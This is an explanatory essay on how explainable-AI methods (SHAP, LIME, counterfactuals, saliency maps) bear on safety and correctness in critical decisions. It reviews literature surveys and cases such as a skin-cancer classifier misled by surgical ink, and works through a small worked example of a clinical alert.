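# Explainable AI as a means to safer and more correct machine learning in critical decisions

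## Critical decisions, opaque models and what an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods that show what a machine-learning model's output depends on. Such a model is a program that derives its rules from examples, and many of the most accurate ones contain far too many numbers for a person to follow. Most work on XAI aims to make users trust these models. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2024) review the literature and ask whether the same methods can also make decisions safer and more often correct where an error can kill, injure or ruin someone.

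*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a skin-cancer classifier, a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Without ink, the network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas and raised 17 false alarms. With ink, it caught all 23 but raised 58 false alarms. When the researchers cropped the photographs down to the lesion, the false alarms fell to three.

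Heatmaps showing how sensitive the network was to each part of the image linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suspect that ink appeared more often in the training photographs of melanomas than of moles. If so, the network had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision.

### What test accuracy leaves open

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training. This test can easily miss a shortcut. If the held-back photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, ink is associated with melanoma in both, and a network that relies on ink scores higher for it. A summary score can also fall only slightly when errors rise sharply. In the skin study, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks melanomas above moles, fell from 0.969 to 0.922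 while false alarms more than tripled.

A high test score can also hide failures on rare inputs. If ten of 10,000 test images show a person in reflective clothing, a detector can miss all ten and still score 99.9%. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, reports a similar failure. The Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test of automatic braking, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Researchers then put reflective strips on a dummy's limbs, much like those on a road worker's outfit, and drove at it at 25 mph. Neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed under any of three levels of street lighting. By contrast, the Mazda had slowed by 84% under the brightest lighting for a dummy dressed in black. A Subaru Forester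 stopped in time in every run but one. IIHS does not know the cause, and the detectors may or may not use machine learning. Either way, the standard test could not reveal the failure because it did not include reflective strips, which are common on roads at night.

Conditions also change between the laboratory and the place of use. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn images of tissue into numerical summaries, from which developers build cancer classifiers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares ten of these models and reports that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from, through its staining and similar traces. Biological features outweighed those traces in only one model, and only slightly. Classifiers built on these models tended to mistake one cancer type for another from the same centre.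 *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising this work, reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides scanned on different scanners. The models' calibration (the match between a stated probability and how often the event occurs) shifted between scanners, while the area under the curve stayed largely stable. A hospital could therefore replace its scanner, see little change in the area under the curve, and no longer know how often a finding rated "90% likely" is actually present.

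### Which decisions count as critical

Wiggerthale and Reich call a system a critical decision system if a wrong decision meets at least one of six criteria:

- it could kill a person immediately;
- it could decide whether a person is saved;
- it affects the stability of a national or international financial market;
- it affects the supply of goods vital for life;
- it could affect a person's health;
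- it could affect a person's opportunities for a good and dignified life.

They offer the list as a working definition for their review and say that other boundaries are possible. It is wider than the older engineering notion of a safety-critical system, which centres on death, injury, property damage and environmental harm. The last criterion adds schooling, asylum and justice, and one of their examples is choosing a school for a child. Environmental harm counts only through its effects on people. The list also sets no threshold of likelihood or severity, so a fitness app that "could affect health" would qualify on a literal reading. The list works better as a guide to where errors have serious consequences than as a test for borderline cases.

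### Trust is not safety

Writers on XAI often conflate trust, trustworthiness, correctness and safety. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) start from a sociological definition, in which one party trusts another if it believes the other will act in its interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. Trust in a model is therefore an attitude of the user. They add that it is always trust in a particular "contract", for instance that the output is correct. Trustworthiness is the model's capacity to keep that contract, whether or not anyone believes it will.

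A dermatologist trusts the skin-cancer network if she is ready to leave a mole alone because the network gave it a low score. The network is trustworthy if it can keep to its stated error rates on the patients she sees. Correctness concerns a single output, in this case whether the mole is harmless. Safety means that harm to patients is acceptably unlikely, and it is a property of the whole arrangement, including the dermatologist, any second examination and the consequences of a mistake. The correctness of an output doesn't by itself determine whether a patient is harmed, since the dermatologist may catch a wrong output or ignore a correct one.

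A misleading explanation can lead people to trust an unsafe model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail classifier that used race and gender to label defendants "risky" or "not risky". Its rules were readable, so the researchers could show them to experts in law and criminal justice and ask whether they trusted the classifier. They then generated a second set of rules that imitated the classifier's outputs but left out race and gender and favoured features that experts expect to see, such as previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts who saw this second set as an explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier than experts who saw its real rules.

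The deception works because features are correlated. If other facts about a defendant reveal race, rules that omit race can reproduce decisions that depend on it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with the model on every case and still mislead. In their experiment, the misleading explanation made experts less likely to object to the classifier, even though the classifier and its errors stayed the same. But they designed the explanation to mislead and asked for opinions instead of observing real bail hearings, so the result shows that explanations can mislead experts this way, but not how often they do.

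Systems can become trusted without being trustworthy, even if nobody intends it. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) describes such systems, some of which gain trust through what amounts to marketing. Still, trust has some bearing on safety. Wiggerthale and Reich point to the remote steering of vehicles and to defence against network attacks, where an operator who hesitates over a correct warning loses critical time.

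Explanations often contribute more to safety by giving users grounds to distrust a model than by giving them grounds to trust it. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) finds that writers who tie explanation to the growth of trust neglect this use. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues illustrate its potential value with a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. A credit model with that accuracy might, for example, be right for 80% of one half of the applicants and 20% of the other half. An explanation that revealed this pattern would not make the model more accurate, but it would let the loan officer know which outputs to disregard.

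### Opaque models and the kinds of explanation

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow by inspecting it. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of methods, place small decision trees, sets of rules and linear models in this class. A decision tree shows the questions that led to an output. A linear model gives each feature a weight, whose size and sign show the strength and direction of the feature's influence. But when two features are correlated, their separate weights no longer show clearly what each contributes, and a weight on a single pixel means little to anyone. Mumuni and Mumuni write that accuracy and interpretability tend to move in opposite directions, but add that simple models compete well on simpler problems.

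Most XAI methods are post hoc, meaning they leave the opaque model unchanged and compute an explanation of its output after training. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people have names for, such as an irregular border, and derives its output from those. Mumuni and Mumuni expect built-in explanations to match the model's actual workings more closely, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

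Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the score for this mole. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. The commonest forms are these:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that states its share in an output. For an image the result is a saliency map, which is what the heatmaps in the skin-cancer study were.
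- A surrogate model is a simple model that a developer trains to imitate an opaque one. The misleading bail rules were a global surrogate.
- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output: with a slightly higher income, the applicant would have got the loan.

None of these forms explains how the model came to depend on a feature. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) gives the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which parts of the image mattered, but also what in the training led to the error, since that suggests where else the system will make it. The skin-cancer heatmaps have the same limit. They pointed to the ink, but did not show whether ink had been too common among the training melanomas, which remained a conjecture.

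### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Such a generator can produce sentences that read well about any decision, with no guarantee that they describe how the model reached it. The paper also considers a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because the judge will act on it.

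An explanation that looks implausible but accurately reflects the model can be very useful. A heatmap centred on surgical ink looks absurd to a dermatologist because it shows the network relying on something it should have ignored. Scoring explanations by how sensible they look would have given this one a low score.

Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe an opaque model's "real reasons" directly and compare an explanation with them. Sheh and Monteath note that infinitely many explanations fit any decision, while only one matches the process that produced it, and that a user may be unable to tell a true account from a rationalisation. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Agreement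 between a surrogate and its model, often called fidelity, is a weak measure of faithfulness because the bail rules could imitate the classifier's outputs and still conceal its use of race. The evidence on the ink is better because the researchers did not rely on the heatmaps alone; they also added ink to the same lesions, and the scores rose.

### Reliability, validation and verification

Wiggerthale and Reich divide the uses of XAI for safety into reliability, validation and verification. Reliability, in their usage, means improving the model until it performs consistently well, for example by using explanations to find a shortcut the model has learned and then retraining it on better data. Validation means checking outputs under realistic conditions. A person sees each output with its explanation, steps in when the output is wrong, and supplies the correction as new training data. Verification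 means proving properties of the model within stated limits, since nobody can prove a model correct for all possible inputs. It should yield an approved range, meaning the inputs for which the developer has cleared the model.

The person using the finished model then goes through the routes in reverse, checking that the case lies within the approved range, examining the output in light of its explanation, and comparing it with her own experience. The skin-cancer researchers in effect proposed such a limit when they advised against giving the network photographs with skin markings. Wiggerthale and Reich present the scheme as a concept that nobody has yet tried in practice.

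Safety engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently. To them, verification means checking that a product meets its written specification, by testing and review as well as by proof, and validation means checking that it serves its purpose in its intended setting. Checking a single output while the system runs would count as monitoring. The difference matters for learned models because no one has a complete written specification of what a pedestrian looks like. A proof about a pedestrian detector can only cover properties that someone has written down, so it may not show whether the detector recognizes a road worker in reflective strips.

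### Who receives an explanation, and when

The same explanation can help one person and be useless to another, because they have different decisions to make.

| Recipient | Stage | What the explanation should help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and evaluation | Whether the model relies on a shortcut, and what to change |
| Assessor | Before release, or after an accident | Whether to approve the model, and for which inputs |
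| Operator | Each output in use | Whether to follow, check or override the output |
| Affected person | After the decision | Whether to accept the decision, contest it or apply again |

Wiggerthale and Reich treat developers and end users as the two main audiences, and borrow a third role from work on aerospace, the "guarantor", an outside person or body that certifies the system. The people affected by a decision often belong to none of these groups. In the credit example of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, the loan officer fears that a borrower will default, while the applicant fears an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. An explanation that reassures the officer may therefore not address the applicant's concern.

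Some systems, such as a car that must brake for a pedestrian, act too quickly for anyone to study a heatmap first. Explanations can make such a car safer only by helping developers and assessors, before the drive or after a crash. Other systems leave people time to read explanations, but Wiggerthale and Reich report that many common ones are hard to understand without training in machine learning.

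Recipients also differ in how faithful an explanation they need. Sheh and Monteath argue that a plausible story may be enough for someone puzzled by a service robot's detour, provided it fits what the robot does. An investigator who has to correct a fault or assign responsibility needs an account drawn from the decision process itself. Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution with any technique that cannot readily supply such an account.

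## What literature reviews have counted

A systematic review gathers the published studies on a question with a fixed search and sorts them by fixed rules, so that another researcher could repeat it. Wiggerthale and Reich conducted one to find out what researchers use XAI for in critical decision systems, which techniques they use most, and how XAI can make machine learning safer there. Counting papers can answer the first two questions, but it gives only indirect evidence on the third, which is about effects.

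### How 508 papers became 84

The two researchers followed SPAR-4-SLR, a published three-stage protocol for gathering, screening and classifying literature. On 10 July 2024 they searched the digital libraries of IEEE and ACM, the main professional bodies for electrical engineering and computing. A paper's title had to contain a word for explanation, a word for machine learning and a word for a critical field, such as "medical", "nuclear" or "autonomous driving". The paper also had to be in English and published in 2020 or later. They chose 2020 because the European Commission and others issued guidelines on trustworthy AI in 2019, and research on XAI grew quickly afterwards.

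The search returned 508 papers, 432 from IEEE and 76 from ACM. After removing two duplicates, the researchers read the abstracts and kept a paper only if XAI was its main topic and it helped answer their three questions. They also excluded reviews. This step removed 422 papers and left 84, of which 74 came from IEEE.

### What the 84 papers contain

Of the 84 papers, 31 propose frameworks, meaning general schemes that combine several components, and 28 propose narrower technical methods. Another 15 are empirical studies, which collect data on a question such as how users perceive explanations. Eight examine a single use case and two are conceptual. Wiggerthale and Reich conclude that research in this area is practical in outlook, since so little of it is purely conceptual. But the same figures suggest that researchers build more than they test: 59 papers propose something new, while fewer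 than one in five is mainly an empirical study. (A paper that proposes a method usually includes some trial of it, so more than 15 contain data.)

Nearly half of the papers concern health. The table gives the four large sectors, each with a typical use from the review.

| Sector | Papers | A typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 38 | A neural network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and LIME marks the regions of the scan that influenced the diagnosis |
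| Digital infrastructure | 20 | A neural network detects intrusions into computer-controlled industrial equipment, and SHAP shows operators which features led to the alarm |
| Transport | 14 | A neural network models how self-driving cars accelerate among other traffic, and SHAP shows which factors matter most |
| Energy | 9 | A neural network predicts whether a power grid's voltage will stay stable, and researchers derive readable security rules from it |

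Of the other three papers, one deals with drinking water, one with finance and one with critical systems in general.

SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features, appears in 32 papers. LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around one input, appears in 18. Class activation mapping, which produces heatmaps for image-recognition networks, appears in eight. A paper can count under several techniques, and five papers apply none.

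These figures are approximate. The table of techniques gives a count of 18 papers for LIME but lists 21, and a count of eight for class activation mapping but lists nine. One of the 84 papers is a survey, although the researchers meant to exclude reviews, and a paper on keeping a car in its lane is classified under digital infrastructure. None of this changes the order of the top three techniques.

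### Four purposes and their bearing on safety

Wiggerthale and Reich find four main purposes: gaining trust, improving models, gaining new knowledge and making decisions faster. They do not count the papers under each.

Trust is at least part of the goal in most of the papers. The reviewers say that trust often has little to do with safety, except where an operator has to act quickly on a warning.

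Using explanations to improve the model has the clearest connection to safety and correctness. If an explanation reveals a bias and the developer removes it, the model should make fewer wrong predictions, each of which could cause an accident in a critical system. The developer still has to measure the retrained model's errors, because a more sensible-looking explanation doesn't prove that there are fewer of them.

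Researchers who seek new knowledge train a model on a poorly understood problem and then study what the model relies on. A network that detects Alzheimer's disease, for instance, might use a sign in the brain that doctors do not yet know. Wiggerthale and Reich see no clear link between this purpose and the model's safety, but doctors who learned of the sign could diagnose the disease earlier. The sign would first need independent confirmation, because it could be a shortcut, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs.

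Faster decisions matter most in network defence and in the control of power grids. An operator who sees why a warning has appeared can respond sooner. However, many explanation techniques need so much computing power that explaining every prediction is impractical in these two fields. Explanations that make operators accept warnings more quickly could also make them accept false ones more quickly.

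### Papers on trust in a sample meant to exclude them

It is odd that so many of the papers aim at trust, because the screening was supposed to remove papers that focus on trust instead of safety. Perhaps the screening was loose, since the researchers judged papers by their abstracts, and an abstract can easily mention both aims. Or perhaps trust is so common a motive in XAI research that even the papers closest to safety share it. Both may be true, and the review doesn't include enough information to tell.

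The 84 papers cannot show how XAI research as a whole divides among its purposes, because the researchers selected them partly by purpose. If the screening worked at all, trust is an even more common purpose in the literature they started from than in the 84 papers.

Wiggerthale and Reich cite only nine of the 84 papers when they discuss how XAI can improve reliability, validation and verification, so the total is not a count of papers about safety. They cite one paper on validation, about lane keeping, and two on verification, about a cancer classifier and a flight guidance system. Another two of the nine report no results on safety. One presents a conceptual model that treats explainability as one of six influences on the safety of medical machine learning, alongside robustness, data management, performance, user interface design and other safety controls. The other sets out the plans of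 SAFEXPLAIN, a European project on certifying AI for cars, trains and spacecraft. The R4VR framework, which the reviewers build from reliability, validation and verification, therefore has much less evidence behind it than the figure of 84 suggests.

### What the search was likely to miss

This search would have excluded the skin-cancer study because its title contains no word for explanation, it dates from 2019, and explanation is not its main topic. Yet the study is an unusually direct case of an explanation helping to expose a dangerous fault. Researchers who find such a fault often name it in the title and mention the heatmap only in the text, so title searches tend to miss the cases that matter most for safety.

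The list of critical fields also has gaps. It includes "disease" and "medical" but not "cancer" or "diagnosis", so the search could miss a paper on explainable cancer diagnosis. It also omits schools, asylum and bail, although the reviewers' definition covers decisions about a person's chances of a dignified life. The reviewers focused on critical infrastructure to keep the search manageable and left the other fields to later work.

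They also acknowledge that searching only two libraries, IEEE and ACM, is a clear limitation. They looked at Scopus and Web of Science, two larger indexes, but judged the papers there too theoretical for a technical review. But IEEE and ACM include few of the medical journals where doctors usually publish trials with patients and colleagues.

The reviewers also did not grade the quality of the studies, so a sketch of a framework and a careful experiment each count as one paper. This particularly weakens the ranking of techniques, which measures how often each is used, not how well it works. Direct comparisons cited in the review disagree. One, on hormonal diseases, found SHAP more stable than LIME and better at generalising. Another, also in healthcare, found LIME and a form of class activation mapping more reliable. A third, on detecting networks of hijacked devices, found DeepLift preferable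 to both SHAP and LIME. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study based on the views of heart-care professionals, states that health researchers return to the same few techniques because those techniques are popular, not because anyone has compared them systematically.

The ranking also depends on the kind of data. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies that classify photographs of the mouth. Grad-CAM, a form of class activation mapping, appears in 31 of them, SHAP in three and LIME in one. Wiggerthale and Reich found nearly the reverse order in a sample that mixes images with tables, sensor readings and network traffic.

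Wiggerthale and Reich looked only at papers on XAI, so they also cannot show how often the builders of critical systems explain their models. Reviews of machine learning for a particular application can, because they include studies without XAI. In the oral-cancer review, 47 of the 127 studies (37%) describe some explanation technique. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* finds one in only 40 of 213 studies (19%). For several of those 40, the review can record only that the researchers used XAI, not which technique. In these two fields, at least, most researchers publish diagnostic models without any explanation.

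### Five roles in autonomous driving

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, cover a single field with a wider search. In September 2023 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE's index, and matched their terms against abstracts and keywords as well as titles. They kept papers that proposed a concrete system and were motivated at least partly by safety or trust. By coincidence they too ended with 84 papers. They sort these by the role the explanation plays in the vehicle or its development:

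- **Interpretable design:** people can read part of the driving system directly. One system, for example, recognises traffic signs by learned rules about colour and shape.
- **Interpretable surrogate models:** a simpler model imitates an opaque one. In one case, a set of decision trees predicts from the conditions in a scene how well a camera-based detector will perform.
- **Interpretable monitoring:** a readable model checks the opaque model's outputs while the car is driving.
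- **Auxiliary explanations:** the opaque model supplies extra information with its output, usually a heatmap.
- **Interpretable validation:** a readable algorithm generates dangerous behaviour by other road users, and developers test the car against it before release.

This classification is more informative about safety than a list of purposes, because it shows where in the system an explanation could prevent harm. A monitor can stop a dangerous manoeuvre, and a simulated near-collision can reveal a fault, whether or not passengers trust the car.

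The largest group, about 35 papers, offers auxiliary explanations. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge that these usually reveal too little about the decision process to improve safety or trustworthiness. They also warn that heatmaps can be fragile, and that attention scores (how heavily a network weights each part of its input) can look plausible while being wrong. Almost all the work on end-to-end driving, in which a single network handles everything from the camera image to the planned path, belongs to this group. These systems are the hardest to inspect, yet they mostly get the kind of explanation that the reviewers rate as least useful for safety.

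By contrast, only five papers deal with interpretable validation, which the reviewers say greatly improves safety. They write that monitoring greatly improves "(perceived) safety", which leaves open whether the cars become safer or only seem so. The reviewers based both ratings on their own judgement and did not pool measurements of crashes or errors. A paper could be included because its writers hoped to improve safety, whether or not they succeeded.

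User studies are also rare. The review's tables list seven papers that include one, and none of these is about monitoring or auxiliary explanations. Most claims that an explanation helps passengers or engineers judge a car correctly have therefore not been tested on those people.

Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough. They propose SafeX, a scheme in which several explanation techniques monitor each part of the driving system and one another, so that if one layer misses a fault, the next may catch it. Like R4VR, SafeX is a concept. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that safety needs other measures, including rigorous testing, documentation and estimates of the model's uncertainty.

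In their broad review, *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) give explanation a larger role, arguing that it is the foundation of responsible AI and supports fairness, robustness, privacy, security and transparency. The two positions are closer than they seem, because much of what Baker and Xiang describe is help with assessment. A developer can use an explanation to see that a model is unfair or fragile. Someone still has to correct the model, and that is hard to do without the additional measures listed by Kuznietsov and colleagues.

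### How often medical researchers test their explanations

*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) provides the most useful counts for assessing safety. Abbas, Jeong and Lee reviewed studies of software that advises doctors on diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and counted which explanation techniques researchers had used and how they had tested the explanations. They searched four databases, including the medical index PubMed, up to May 2025 and selected 62 studies from 1,824 records.

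Of the 62 studies:

- 16 measured fidelity, which the reviewers define as how closely the explanation approximates the model's decision logic;
- 10 checked whether explanations stayed stable when the input changed slightly;
- 9 asked clinicians to rate the explanations for trust or agreement;
- 6 measured whether heatmaps overlapped with the regions that experts had marked;
- 18 involved clinicians in development or evaluation.

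Meanwhile, 87% of the studies reported that their models had become more interpretable. Since only about a quarter measured fidelity, many of these claims must rest on something weaker, such as the impression that an explanation makes sense. A heatmap can overlap well with an expert's marking even if the model's output did not depend on the marked area.

Abbas and colleagues scored the quality of each study on a ten-point checklist and excluded those with fewer than five points. The checklist gives one point for measuring fidelity and one for involving clinicians, so a study could pass without doing either, as at least 28 of the 62 did. Other items, such as a clear clinical aim and a description of the data, show that a study is well reported but not that its explanations help anyone.

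The subtitle calls the work a meta-analysis, which normally means combining the measured effects of several studies into one estimate, but the reviewers explain that the studies differed too much for that. They report that clinician trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with accurate models and high measured fidelity than in studies that did not measure their explanations. The studies used different models and doctors, so fidelity may not be the cause. The outcome is again trust, which does not show that the doctors made fewer mistakes.

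Most of the studies (62%) used data from real hospitals or patient registries. But only 29% shared their complete code, and fewer than 10% tested whether their results held up on other datasets or at other hospitals.

### Where the reviews agree

The reviews largely find the same methods in use. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review of imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation, finds Grad-CAM most often in imaging, and SHAP and LIME in diagnosis and rehabilitation. Abbas and colleagues report a similar split, with Grad-CAM used for images and SHAP for tables of patient data. In driving, heatmaps are common for camera images, and SHAP is common for explaining an opaque planner.

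The reviews also report similar purposes for explainable AI, though the match is less exact. Supporting the user and improving the model appear throughout, and trust is the most common motive. Wiggerthale and Reich describe the same emphasis in earlier reviews of energy systems and cyber security, which cover safety only briefly or focus mainly on trust.

Several reviewers share doubts about common explanation methods. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* names SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most common tools in medicine, and reports concerns that their explanations are unfaithful or unstable and often don't show how uncertain they are. *Explainable AI in healthcare* notes that studies inconsistently report faithfulness, stability and effects on clinical work. Kuznietsov and colleagues raise similar objections to Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP), attention scores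 and saliency maps in driving.

This agreement is good evidence of what researchers do but weaker evidence of what works, because the reviews draw on overlapping literature. Wiggerthale and Reich, Kuznietsov and colleagues, and Abbas and colleagues also do not compare the rate of wrong decisions with and without explanations. The counts provide little evidence about generative AI. Kuznietsov and colleagues found few generative methods in their sample, and Abbas and colleagues say that recent ways of explaining large language models are barely represented in theirs.

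Abbas and colleagues propose seven hypotheses for more informative studies, each of which a trial could refute. One is that heatmaps make doctors more likely to notice a model's errors and less likely to follow wrong advice, provided researchers also measure how accurately the heatmaps locate the disease. Another is that when patients or equipment change, explanations become less faithful before the model becomes less accurate. If that is right, regularly checking the explanations would give a hospital early warning that its model was beginning to fail.

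## How the main explanation methods work

Explanation methods differ in what they explain as well as in how they calculate it, as a small invented example shows. A hospital model uses two yes-or-no findings, low blood pressure and high lactate, to estimate the probability that a patient will deteriorate within a day. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model raises an alert if this probability is at least 0.5.

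| Low blood pressure | High lactate | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |

A model raises an alert for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate. Low blood pressure alone adds 0.20 to the predicted risk and high lactate alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The explanation methods differ mainly in how they treat the extra 0.20, which appears only when both findings are present.

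### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline, the expected output when no feature is known.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. In this example, the baseline is a patient with neither low blood pressure nor high lactate. Adding low blood pressure first raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. Adding it second raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, a change of 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. High lactate adds 0.10 if it comes first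 and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.50, the total rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

With M features, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other division of this kind has all three properties they consider desirable, including that the shares add up to the output.

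These values show a developer which features moved an output away from the baseline, and by how much. A large value for something irrelevant, such as the type of scanner, suggests that the model relies on a shortcut. However, the values don't predict what the model would output if a finding were absent. Subtracting lactate's value of 0.20 from the predicted risk of 0.60 suggests a risk of 0.40 for the same patient with normal lactate, but the model gives 0.30.

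The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 30 features produce more than a billion sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of feature combinations and estimates the values by weighted regression. Shapley values are much easier to compute for linear models. If the features are independent, each value is the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average.

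### How the baseline and correlated features change a SHAP value

Most models need a value for every input, so a SHAP calculation has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, or something suited to the data, such as a blurred image. The choice changes what the prediction is compared with.

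The values of 0.30 and 0.20 compare the patient with someone who has neither finding. We could instead compare her with the average patient on a ward where half the patients have low blood pressure and, independently, half have high lactate. The baseline would then rise to 0.30, and the Shapley values would fall to 0.175 and 0.125. In an intensive care unit where almost everyone has both findings, the baseline would be close to 0.60 and both values close to zero. The near-zero value for blood pressure would mean only that this patient's blood pressure is typical for the unit, but a doctor might conclude from it that the model ignores blood pressure.

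When features are correlated, the result also depends on how the calculation fills in an unknown feature. It can use values from all patients, which gives a marginal value, or only values from patients who match this one on the known features, which gives a conditional value. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose the ward's records also contain a box that nurses tick whenever blood pressure is low, and the model ignores it. The marginal approach gives the box a value of zero, but the conditional approach gives it 0.083, the same as blood pressure, because a tick means that blood pressure is low, which raises the expected risk. Lactate gets the remaining 0.133.

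A developer looking for a shortcut needs the marginal value, which shows whether the model uses the box. But the marginal approach runs the model on patients who cannot exist, such as one with low blood pressure and no tick. A model that uses the box might give arbitrary outputs for them, since it saw no such cases in training. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, but to make the calculation practical they often assume the features are independent. Two studies that report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

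### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how LIME builds its simple model around one input:

1. Make many variants of the input by switching off random parts of it, such as words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Run the opaque model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Select at most K features and fit a linear model g to the opaque model f, making the weighted error Σ π × (f − g)² as small as possible.

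The deterioration model has only four possible inputs. If they are weighted equally, the best linear fit starts at 0.05 and adds 0.30 for low blood pressure and 0.20 for high lactate. It predicts 0.55 for the patient with both findings, where the model gives 0.60. A sum of separate effects cannot represent the extra risk from the combination, so the fit is off by 0.05 in all four cases. The two coefficients match the Shapley values from the first calculation. With equal weights, they always match for two features, but not generally for more.

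LIME normally gives closer variants more weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for the patient herself, ½ for each variant with one finding, and ¼ for the variant with neither. The coefficients become 0.33 and 0.23, and the prediction improves to 0.58. If the variant with neither finding has no weight, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.30, which are exactly the drops in risk from removing each finding. The setting σ, which controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance, can therefore change the explanation considerably. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing such settings by rules of thumb.

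The explanation also varies from run to run because LIME chooses the variants at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Using 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained an output from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes, which is too long for an urgent decision but acceptable for an investigation after an accident.

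LIME can help a developer or assessor find which features the model is most sensitive to near a particular case. It can fail if the model's behaviour is far from linear even near that case, or if the relevant feature isn't something LIME can switch off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of image patches can explain. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the variants, so that users can recognise a poor explanation.

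### Counterfactuals and three correct answers

To find a counterfactual explanation for an alert, a developer searches for the input x′ closest to the patient's input x for which the risk falls below the threshold:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5

The patient's predicted risk is 0.30 without high lactate and 0.20 without low blood pressure. Removing either finding cancels the alert, which gives two counterfactuals. Identifying them takes only two runs of this model, but for a model with many numerical inputs it requires a search. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single run.

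The nurse now has three accounts of the same alert:

| Question | Low blood pressure | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the rise from 0.10 to 0.60 belongs to each finding? | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| What coefficients does the best equally weighted linear fit have? | 0.30 | 0.20 (predicted risk: 0.55) |
| Would the alert have appeared without this finding? | No | No |

All three are correct. The Shapley values divide the whole rise, the linear fit approximates the model across all four cases, and the counterfactuals concern only the alert.

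The difference matters if the nurse suspects a faulty measurement. She should check both blood pressure and lactate, because an error in either could have caused a false alert. The Shapley values rank blood pressure first, which might lead her to repeat only that reading. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.25, removing low blood pressure would still cancel the alert, but removing high lactate would not. The Shapley values would stay the same because they do not depend on the threshold.

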